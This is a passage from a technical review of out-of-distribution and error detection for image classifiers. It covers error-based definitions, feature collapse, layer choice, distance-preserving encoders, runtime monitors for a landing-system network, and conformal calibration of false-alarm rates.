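Guérin and colleagues then asked how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They could simulate one because they knew which data set each image came from. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of these had new classes, three had altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Testing two networks on each pairing made 54 scenarios.

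When the OOD images showed new classes, every alarm from the perfect detector was justified, since a classifier can't correctly label an image whose class isn't among its labels. But in most of these scenarios the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on ordinary test images. With altered images and attacks it missed a larger share, and many of its alarms were for images the classifier labelled correctly.

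These percentages depend on the mixture of inputs. The ResNet-34 above is wrong on 6.3% of unaltered images. If it receives 10,000 of those and 10,000 images of new classes, it makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of them. If only one input in a thousand shows a new class, a million inputs produce about 1,000 errors on new classes and 63,000 on familiar ones, and the same detector catches less than 2%. It may still be worthwhile if errors on new classes do much more harm than errors on familiar ones.

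The choice of goal also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors, and the pairwise rankings changed when they counted the errors caught instead of the OOD inputs. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training features and flags anything outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD inputs.

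The ResNet-34 also misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images are ID by definition, but an error detector should not learn to accept them. Fitting Outside-the-Box without misclassified training images raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of its alarms were correct either way. The gain was small but consistent across scenarios. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose detectors' thresholds, also uses the error-based definition, partly because it avoids the ambiguity of "OOD".

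### The same picture under different classifiers

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, came to the same definition from a dispute about covariate shift. Some researchers want a photograph classifier's detector to reject every sketch of a dog, and others want it to accept them all. Averly and Chao propose that the detector should accept a test image x with true label y if the classifier f gives f(x) = y, and reject it otherwise. Neither blanket policy is then right unless the classifier recognises all of the sketches or none of them.

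Real classifiers fall in between. Averly and Chao tested several on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in styles such as painting and cartoon. Their detector accepted images whose softmax confidence was above a threshold, set so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs would pass. Two of the classifiers use CLIP, whose training on varied captioned images makes it more robust to changes of style.

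| Classifier | Labelled correctly | Accepted | Wrong but accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36% | 72% | 35% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 61% | 92% | 32% |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14 | 88% | 96% | 8% |

The last column is the accepted share minus the correct share, which is the smallest possible share of images that are both accepted and misclassified. Down the table, the detector gets worse at detecting the change of style, since it accepts more and more of the altered images. The system as a whole gets better at avoiding wrong answers, but that improvement comes from the classifier. Even in the last row, at least two thirds of the classifier's errors get past the detector.

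Averly and Chao compared five scores across many classifiers. Softmax confidence was generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, both on ordinary photographs and on images with covariate shift. No score was consistently best on new classes. More accurate classifiers usually made errors that were easier to detect, but a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than many others and its errors were harder to detect.

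The survey by Yang and colleagues includes a broader definition, under which a detector should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The second condition depends on what the people who deploy the model want. A hospital may want a classifier to answer only on scans exactly like its training scans. The detector should then reject any other scan, even if the classifier would be right about it.

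### Why features and confidence fit this definition

An encoder can distort a measure of how unfamiliar an input is, but its features are obvious evidence for predicting errors, because the network computes its answer from them. The model can be written as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ is the encoder and h is the final layers. A change in x that leaves φ(x) the same can't change the answer.

Confidence is even more directly relevant. If the softmax probabilities are accurate, the chance that the model's answer is wrong is

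P(error | x) = 1 − max over k of P(y = k | x)

Flagging low-confidence predictions is then the same as flagging likely errors. But training fits these probabilities only to ID data, so they may be badly wrong on OOD data.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, would reserve the term "OOD detector" for methods that examine the input. An alarm triggered by abnormal features does not show whether the input is unusual or the network has misread an ordinary one, but an error detector does not need to distinguish the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* goes further and defines the model's scope by its features. An input is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its final layers are known to rely on. If those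 features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident.

But an error depends on the correct answer as well as the model's answer, and a change in x can alter the correct answer without altering φ(x). In the two-coordinate example, this happens to A = (1, 8) if a large x₂ marks an unknown kind of object. It also happens in trained networks. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', which is called feature collapse, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The network was wrong about every dog, so the error-based definition requires a detector to flag them all, but the network's features contained almost no sign of a problem.

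### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argue that confidence scores mix uncertainty about which known label fits an input (label uncertainty) with uncertainty about whether the input came from another distribution (OOD uncertainty). They give examples of each occurring without the other.

Many ImageNet photographs have several valid labels, such as a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Classifiers were much less certain about these multi-label photographs than about other ImageNet photographs. Using uncertainty to separate the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were as certain about pictures of striped textures, which are OOD, as about ImageNet photographs, so detection was close to chance.

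The language model BART showed a similar problem. Li and colleagues used a version trained on Multi-NLI, a set of sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time. At a threshold that accepts 95% of Multi-NLI, a random score would also accept 95% of any other dataset. Uncertainty scores did little or no better, accepting more than 95% of SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, and more than 92% of QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

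Whether these results are failures depends on the definition.

| Result | If OOD means "from another distribution" | If OOD means "likely to be wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence on photographs with several valid labels | False alarm | Correct warning if the chosen label is likely to count as wrong |
| High confidence on striped textures | Missed alarm | Missed alarm |
| High confidence on SNLI | Missed alarm | Correct to accept wherever BART's answer is right |

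SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART can label its examples correctly. Judging the result by errors would require BART's accuracy on SNLI, which FPR95 does not measure. The striped textures are the only case where confidence is a failure under both definitions.

Errors can be ambiguous too, as the photographs that fit several labels show. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a classifier that answers "keyboard" for a photograph labeled "mouse" is marked wrong, although most people would accept its answer. Guérin and colleagues raise the related question of whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog.

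One response is to split label uncertainty further, using an ensemble of networks that all fit the training data. Let H be the entropy of a set of class probabilities, p the probabilities from one network, and E the average over networks:

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + disagreement

If two networks both give cat and dog 50% each, the total uncertainty is one bit and the disagreement is zero. If one is sure of cat and the other of dog, the total is again one bit, but all of it is disagreement. This disagreement, called epistemic uncertainty, should be low for ambiguous but familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited training data the networks would all agree, yet OOD inputs would still exist. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty about its final layer. More training data made detection worse, until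 it was close to a single network's.

Other studies find that a method can be good at detecting OOD inputs but poor at predicting errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at spotting a model's mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report that training CIFAR-100 classifiers on images with patches pasted in from other images improved detection of handwritten digits as OOD, but made confidence less useful for identifying mistakes on CIFAR-100 itself.

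They suggest using separate scores for the two jobs and accepting an input only if it passes both thresholds. On the OpenOOD tests, this clearly helped with far-OOD inputs but made little difference with near-OOD ones. Their main metric uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on the test data. Two scores can never do worse on this metric than either score alone, because one of the thresholds can be set to accept everything, so the small near-OOD gains are weak evidence that using two scores helps.

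### Retraining, labels and lucky guesses

An error-based verdict on an input applies only to the model whose errors define it. Averly and Chao see this as an advantage, because a better model should reject fewer inputs. But engineers then have to re-test the detector every time they update the model.

Testing an error detector also requires the correct answer for every input, while an OOD test needs only the source of each input. Guérin and colleagues consider error detectors easy to test because researchers already have labelled test sets. Testing is harder once the model is in use, because people use it on inputs that nobody has labelled.

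In a two-class problem, a perfect error detector would turn the model into a perfect classifier, since one could reverse every flagged answer. Perfect error detection on familiar classes is therefore at least as hard as the original task.

Finally, a model can be right by luck. At brightness factor 4, the ResNet-34 was right on 38% of images. If it recognised some of them and guessed at random among ten classes on the rest, about 7 of those 38 percentage points would be lucky guesses. Under a rule that checks only whether f(x) = y, the detector should accept them. Using the probability of an error avoids this problem, because it depends on how often the model fails on similar inputs. But someone then has to decide which inputs are similar, which is what densities and distances were meant to determine.

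### Operating limits set before the model exists

Safety engineers have another way to decide when a system should not be trusted. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe how developers specify an operational design domain before they collect data or train a model. This domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, with limits such as a maximum wind speed or amount of rain. The safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, applies only within those limits.

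Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operating limits. A rare European sign is inside them, but the training data may barely cover it. The model may also fail to learn another European sign because of its training settings. An error-based detector should flag all three if the model misreads them. Only the Chinese sign violates the operating limits, and it would still violate them if a retrained model happened to read it correctly.

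The limits depend partly on the model, because testing can show that developers need to revise them. They also don't prevent errors on permitted inputs, so Dario and colleagues combined three kinds of monitor for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angles against the operating limits. The second flagged images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The third flagged unusual values in the network's last layer before the output, using boxes fitted only to correct detections.

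Only 64% of the images in the existing training set were within the operating limits, and the researchers removed the rest before training. They then tested the monitors on ordinary images and on artificially corrupted ones. Each entry in the last two columns gives the share of the network's errors that the monitor caught, followed by the share of correct answers that it rejected.

| Test images | Network wrong | Image-property monitor | Feature monitor |
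|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

On ordinary images, the image-property monitor was hardly better than rejecting images at random. The position monitor was similar, catching 23% of errors and rejecting 20% of correct answers. The feature monitor caught about as many errors but rejected far fewer correct answers, as we would expect on the error-based view.

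In heavy fog and heavy noise, the image-property monitor caught nearly every error by rejecting nearly everything. That is reasonable in noise, where the network was usually wrong, but in fog it discarded mostly correct answers. It was much less sensitive to frosted-glass blur, catching 19% of errors at the mildest level, 16% at the middle level and 70% at the heaviest. In noise, the feature monitor flagged correct answers far more often than wrong ones, probably because it examines only the runways that the network detects. If noise hides the runway completely, it has nothing to check. A rule that treats missing features as grounds for rejection, like the one in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, might catch these cases.

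Dario and colleagues recommend checking the operating limits first, then the image, then the features. On ordinary images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the network's errors and rejected 39% of its correct answers, which the researchers consider too many false alarms for a safety-critical system.

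## Whether learned features keep what a detector needs

Every feature-based detector depends on what the encoder keeps. In heavy noise, the feature monitor that Dario and colleagues tested had little to check, because the network had stopped finding runways. This dependence is Li and colleagues' main objection to such detectors. They argue that testing whether an input leads to unusual features answers the wrong question, because an unfamiliar input can have the same features as a familiar one.

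### The limit that an encoder sets

The total variation distance measures how well any detector could tell two distributions apart. Let P be the distribution of ID inputs and Q the distribution of OOD inputs. Each assigns a probability to any set of inputs A, and the distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of | Q(A) − P(A) |

If a detector flags the inputs in A, then Q(A) is its catch rate and P(A) is its false-alarm rate. The catch rate therefore can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than the total variation distance TV(P, Q), which is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

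A feature-based detector flags some set B of feature vectors, which amounts to flagging every input whose features land in B. So every feature-based detector is also a detector on inputs. The reverse is not true, because a detector on inputs can flag one of two inputs that share the same features and accept the other. The maximum for features covers fewer sets, and it can't be larger:

TV(P_φ, Q_φ) ≤ TV(P, Q)

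P_φ and Q_φ are the distributions of the features. The inequality holds for any encoder, whatever its size, architecture or training.

In the two-coordinate example, where the encoder keeps only x₁, suppose the OOD inputs follow the training distribution with x₂ shifted by 8.

| | On the input (x₁, x₂) | On the feature x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Highest possible catch rate with 5% false alarms | over 99.99% | 5% |

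A detector that uses the input can separate the two groups almost perfectly by flagging everything with x₂ above 4. The feature has the same distribution in both groups, so a detector that uses only the feature does no better than chance. Changing or combining scores doesn't help, because Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and softmax confidence are all computed from the features. When Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence, some models became better at detecting photographs of textures, but there was no clear benefit on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

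The inequality compares the best possible detectors, which are not available in practice. An encoder can lower the best achievable performance and still improve the detectors that people can build. For example, density-based detection failed on the pixels of house-number images but worked on a ResNet-18's features. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the information a detector needs is lost in real encoders.

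### A detector that has seen the answers

Li and colleagues' network for classifying airplanes, cats and trucks is the clearest case so far of learned features losing what a detector needs. It classified 95% of those images correctly, yet the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance at detecting dogs. They found a similar problem in the class scores of LeNet-5, a much smaller network. After training on automobiles and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

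A low AUROC for one detector does not prove that the features lack the information, because another detector might find it. Li and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled ID and OOD features. Real detectors don't have the OOD examples. They trained oracles on features from four ImageNet networks (two ResNets and two vision transformers), using three OOD sets, and tested each oracle on images it had not seen. On the harder sets, even the oracles could not fully separate ID from OOD images.

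They then divided the Mahalanobis score's errors into parts. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.75 on all the features, 0.86 on the most useful directions in feature space, and the oracle has 0.92. The total shortfall of 0.25 breaks down as follows:

| Part of the shortfall | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable features | 1 − 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Irrelevant features | 0.86 − 0.75 | 0.11 |
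| Other causes | 0.92 − 0.86 | 0.06 |

Li and colleagues looked for the most useful directions by pooling ID and OOD features, computing the directions in which the pooled features vary most, and keeping the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, which means that much of the information that seems lost is still in the features, mixed with variation unrelated to the shift.

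This method requires knowing the OOD data, and the best directions depend on that data. For the smaller transformer, the directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist photographs harder to detect. Two well-known methods that estimate the irrelevant part from ID data alone gave the transformers little or no improvement.

Li and colleagues describe the oracle's own error as irreducible for any feature-based method, but the oracle is a linear classifier, so its error can't establish this. Suppose the ID features follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and the OOD features lie on a circle of radius 5 with the same centre. No straight line separates the two groups, and a linear oracle has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet flagging every point more than 4 from the centre catches all the OOD inputs and wrongly flags only 0.03% of the ID inputs. The same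 problem could easily arise with features from a thousand classes, where unfamiliar classes may lie in small pockets between the familiar ones. The Mahalanobis score is nonlinear, so it could in principle outperform the oracle.

The oracle's error is therefore better understood as an upper estimate of what the features have lost. Some of it may also come from the images, since a photograph from an unfamiliar class may also contain a familiar object. Li and colleagues showed the dogs overlapping with the cats, but their plot covers only the two directions in which the features vary most, and the groups may separate in others.

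### Why training discards information

Classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) identified this objective as a cause of classifiers losing information about the input, because it does not push a network to use more than a few features that predict the label well.

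Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the result with a classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 as its class scores and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to a ResNet-18's. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. On an ordinary ResNet-152, they gradually adjusted an image until its class scores closely matched those of another.

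This is strong evidence against relying on class scores, but weaker evidence against relying on features. The reversible network lost no information. The change was visible in the numbers it didn't use to classify the image, so a detector that used all of them could have found it. The researchers also constructed these images, so the experiment doesn't show how often natural inputs share the same scores.

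Yang and colleagues, who proved the theorem on domain features, start from an idealised training objective in which an encoder produces a representation z by minimising

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term is the information that z contains about the input x, and the second is the information that z contains about the label y, weighted by β. A domain feature is by definition independent of the features that determine the class. Storing one bit about this feature raises the first term by one bit and leaves the second unchanged, so the best encoder stores none. Real training does not compress this thoroughly, so the theorem needs an experimental test.

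Yang and colleagues used 11 datasets, each containing one kind of image, such as colon tissue, satellite photographs or playing cards. For each dataset they withheld a third of the classes, trained on the rest, and tested detection of both the withheld classes and images from other domains. The table gives average AUROCs for the nearest-neighbour score, excluding one unusual dataset of rocks.

| Encoder | Withheld classes | Other domains |
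|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, as pretrained | 0.65 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The first two rows have the same architecture, starting weights and score, so the difference comes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made new classes easier to detect and new domains harder to detect, as the theorem predicts. But the AUROC on other domains is 0.91, far above the 0.5 that complete collapse would give.

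Results on colon tissue are also evidence against complete collapse. At the threshold that caught 95% of images from other domains, softmax confidence wrongly flagged 53% of ordinary tissue images, while the Mahalanobis score, computed from the same ResNet-50, wrongly flagged only 12.5%. The features therefore contained a lot of information about the domain that softmax confidence didn't use. So a detector can fail even when the information it needs is in the features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not measure the lost information directly.

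### Broad pretraining and scale

A natural response to this criticism is to use an encoder trained on many kinds of images. In the table, frozen DINOv2 detects unfamiliar domains almost perfectly, but its AUROC on withheld classes is poor, at 0.65. An encoder trained on everyday photographs is less likely to learn the differences between types of tissue.

Yang and colleagues combine the two encoders. They first filter new images using the frozen DINOv2 features, rejecting any image whose distance to its 50th nearest training image exceeds that of 99% of training images. An ordinary detector then checks the remaining images using the fine-tuned features. When both stages used nearest-neighbour distance, the AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.99 on other domains but fell from 0.76 to 0.74 on withheld classes.

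DINOv2 may have already seen images like the OOD ones, which would give it an unfair advantage. Yang and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing it on colon tissue images and chest X-rays, which they expected to be new to it, and it separated them almost perfectly. The filter was less reliable on the rock dataset, which includes outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop. These outliers pushed the threshold so high that many images from other domains passed.

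Scale also helps with new classes, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on ImageNet-OOD. The largest was ViT-G/14, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, and with its features the oracle still ranked more than 5% of ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order. The best of six standard detectors did worse than the oracle at every scale, and choosing the most useful directions closed much of the gap. So irrelevant features remain a problem even in the largest models.

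Softmax confidence also becomes a better detector with scale. Its FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 0.83 with a ResNet-18 to 0.56 with ViT-G/14, and on textures it fell from 0.71 to 0.48.

Part of the benefit may come from seeing the OOD classes during pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection generally improves with accuracy on ImageNet. But among the most accurate models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected ImageNet-OOD far better than others of similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD was drawn from ImageNet-21K, which is larger than ImageNet, so the encoders of these models had already learned about the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

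Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, also found that detection depends on the pretraining data. They trained detectors with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and tested them on five OOD sets. For one method, based on a ResNet-50, the average detection score was 80 out of 100 without pretraining. It fell to 72 with pretraining on a tenth of CIFAR-100, but rose to 82 with all of CIFAR-100 and to 90 with ImageNet.

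### Earlier layers

If the last layer discards too much, a detector could use an earlier one. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so the total variation distance can only stay the same or shrink with depth. But an earlier layer also has more irrelevant variation, so a real detector may do better or worse there.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues fitted a boundary around the training features at each layer, then chose the layer with the fewest errors on a sample OOD set. The best layer was always an early one. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they chose the same layer with each of four OOD sets, which suggests that the sample need not match the OOD inputs that arrive later. But the best layer changed when they trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100.

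Later work on larger networks reached a different result. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested seven types of vision network with ImageNet as the ID set, and most did best at the last layer. A difference in method could explain this. Abdelzad and colleagues fitted a new detector to each layer, whereas Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each layer's features through the network's own final stage. That stage was trained only on the last layer's features, so a poor result may be weak evidence of what the earlier layer contains.

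Averaging the scores of several layers worked better. Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the layers without OOD data, by looking for the combination that gave ID images the most concentrated scores. On one version of CLIP, combining layers reduced the average FPR95 from 0.42 to 0.31. It fell from 0.57 to 0.26 on textures but rose from 0.37 to 0.46 on SUN, a set of photographs of scenes. Supervised transformers hardly benefited from combining layers.

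The best layer seems to depend on the kind of shift. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the last layer of a vision transformer was best for NINCO, a set of photographs of new classes, while earlier layers were better for textures and for corrupted ImageNet photographs. Adding earlier layers helped the nearest-neighbour score but sometimes hurt a version of the Mahalanobis score. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that using an oracle to pick the best layer of a ResNet-18 greatly improved detection of covariate shift. The best layer differed between OOD sets, however, so an engineer who picks one in advance has to guess which shift will occur.

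Separate evidence suggests that last layers discard useful information. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compared classifiers trained on earlier layers with those trained on the last layer, using six datasets with shifted test images. The best earlier layer generally gave higher accuracy. The experiment shows that the information exists, but because it measured classification accuracy rather than detection, it doesn't show that a detector could use that information without labelled examples.

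### Encoders that preserve distances

Engineers can also try to prevent feature collapse during training. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with two clusters of points in a plane. They trained a network to separate the clusters and fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network squashed the plane onto a single line, so a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes.

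Their remedy is an encoder that roughly preserves distances. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, state the requirement as a two-sided Lipschitz bound. For any two inputs x and x′,

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a huge change in the features. The encoder in the two-coordinate example violates the lower bound. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 8) are 8 apart but have the same feature, so no positive L₁ works.

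Liu and colleagues enforce the bound in residual networks, whose blocks each add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the distance between two outputs of g is at most α times the distance between the corresponding inputs, with α below 1, then the distance between the block's outputs is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance between its inputs. To keep α small, they repeatedly rescale each layer's weights during training, a technique called spectral normalization.

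The guarantee weakens with depth because the factors multiply. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the encoder may shrink one distance about a thousandfold and stretch another 58-fold. Batch normalization, a standard step that rescales features, can also break the upper bound. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it could stretch distances by a factor of about 12, so they constrained it as well.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' image encoder also reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this over the whole input space gives some different inputs identical features, so the lower bound cannot hold everywhere. It might still hold among images close to the training data, but OOD images may be far from that data.

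In their main comparison, van Amersfoort and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and house numbers as the OOD set. One detector's AUROC was 0.498 with an unconstrained VGG-19 encoder and 0.959 with a constrained Wide ResNet. Only the latter has residual connections, so the improvement may come from the architecture. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison. The feature densities of clothing images and digits overlapped in a LeNet and a VGG-16, but not in a constrained ResNet-18.

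Liu and colleagues ran a fairer test by training the same Wide ResNet with and without spectral normalization. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection performance, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data | OOD data | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.876 | 0.923 |
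| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.801 |

The constraint helped every time, but the unconstrained network already detected house numbers well. This suggests that most of van Amersfoort and colleagues' large improvement came from changing the architecture. Charpentier and colleagues likewise attribute most of the protection against collapse to residual connections.

The main objection to the bound is that, for images, spectral normalization uses ordinary pixel distance on the bound's two outer sides, and pixel distance is a poor guide to content. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a goldfinch photograph. A change of size 19 in pixel distance is enough to replace the bird with a pineapple, but random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. The lower bound sets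 the same minimum on how far each change must move the encoder's output.

A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classification. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify all other images perfectly, by giving each one the label of its nearest example.

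Liu and colleagues reply that the two bounds should give a meaningful distance, because the upper one limits the encoder's response to trivial pixel changes and the lower one keeps the encoder sensitive to important ones. But neither bound distinguishes trivial changes from important ones. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) varied the strength of such constraints and found no strong link with detection. They suspect pixel distance is the reason. Charpentier and colleagues found that the constraint could improve detection on simple data such as handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

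### When losing information helps

Charpentier and colleagues also found that the constraint made classifiers less accurate on shifted data. They trained a network on plain handwritten digits and tested it on coloured ones. Colour doesn't affect which digit an image shows, and an encoder that had to preserve it made more mistakes. Classifiers benefit from ignoring such changes, and designers often build them to do so. For example, convolutional networks respond similarly to an object wherever it appears in the image.

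Removing irrelevant features can also help a detector, because they hide relevant ones. Li and colleagues show this in oracle experiments and accept the point despite their criticism of features. They argue that a detector needs a coarse representation because every new image differs from the training images in some way. The representation should capture the attributes that separate ID from OOD inputs and ideally nothing else. They add that these attributes depend on what the user counts as OOD, and may be hard to specify even when the user knows what that is.

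An encoder loses nothing that matters for detection if the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) can be computed from φ(x) alone, because the best detector then needs only the features. In the two-coordinate example, if the OOD inputs are centred at (6, 0), the logarithm of the ratio is 6x₁ − 18, which depends only on x₁. The encoder therefore keeps everything the detector needs, and discarding x₂ removes a source of false alarms. If the OOD inputs are centred at (0, 8), the logarithm is 8x₂ − 32, so the same encoder discards the only coordinate that helps detect them.

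Training a classifier aims neither to keep nor to discard the information a detector needs. Some features that separate the known classes also reveal unknown ones, but others don't. For example, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks could use fur to recognise cats, but fur could not distinguish them from dogs, an unknown class.

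## What a detector can guarantee under each definition

If a network is trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, an engineer can guarantee a limit on how often its detector rejects images of those classes, because setting the limit takes only ID data, which the engineer has. The engineer can't guarantee that the detector will flag a dog or any other OOD input, since that guarantee would have to cover inputs that nobody has collected yet.

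### Limiting false alarms

Suppose an engineer has a finished score s(x) and n ID inputs that played no part in building it. These are the calibration inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least s(x)) / (1 + n)

The detector raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the engineer will accept.

With 999 calibration inputs and α at 5%, the detector raises an alarm only if no more than 49 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, which puts the new input among the 50 highest of 1,000. An ID input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places and has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50. Ties only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

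This argument requires the 1,000 inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. It does not require bell curves, an accurate density model or a good encoder, so it applies equally to a density on pixels, a distance on features or a likelihood ratio. In the two-coordinate example, the input A = (1, 8) would almost certainly get the lowest possible p-value, 0.001, from its distance in input space, and about 0.32 from its distance in feature space. The detectors disagree about A, but both keep false alarms to 5%. A detector that gave every input a random score would also keep false alarms to 5%, but it would catch only 5% of OOD inputs.

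The same counting can also work for the error-based definition. If the engineer calibrates only on inputs that the model labels correctly, the detector will reject at most 5% of correct answers. This requires labels for the calibration inputs.

The guarantee of at most 5% false alarms can fail if an engineer calibrates the threshold on training images. These usually get lower OOD scores than new ID images do, so the threshold will be too low and the detector will raise too many false alarms. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average rate over all ID inputs. If 5% of a hospital's scans are of children, a detector that rejected every child's scan and no others would meet the limit.

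The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For continuous scores, the false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution. With 999 calibration inputs, its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, and about 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 inputs, the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

### Combining several scores under one limit

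Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider the average over calibration sets too weak for deployment, since a working system has only one. They want a limit that holds for that set with high probability and covers several scores at once.

They also define OOD differently, because they think an OOD detector should find outputs that people can't trust, while a test of the input alone finds outliers. They take the ID distribution to be the joint distribution of inputs and the model's predictions, and call a new example OOD if its input and true label together do not follow that distribution. An example can be OOD because the input is unfamiliar or because the model has not learned how the input relates to its label.

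A detector never sees the true label, so it has to use the model's prediction. But if the model is right on nearly all of its training data, its predictions there match the labels, and the definition no longer depends on the model. Magesh and colleagues conclude that a detector needs other quantities from inside the network, such as the features of several layers. This is a reason to look at features, but it doesn't show which ones will help. The false-alarm limit doesn't depend on the definition, because its proof requires only that the calibration inputs come from the same source as the new ID inputs.

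Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute K scores for the new input and convert each into a conformal p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the i-th smallest with the limit αi / (K·C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
4. Raise an alarm if any p-value is at or below its limit.

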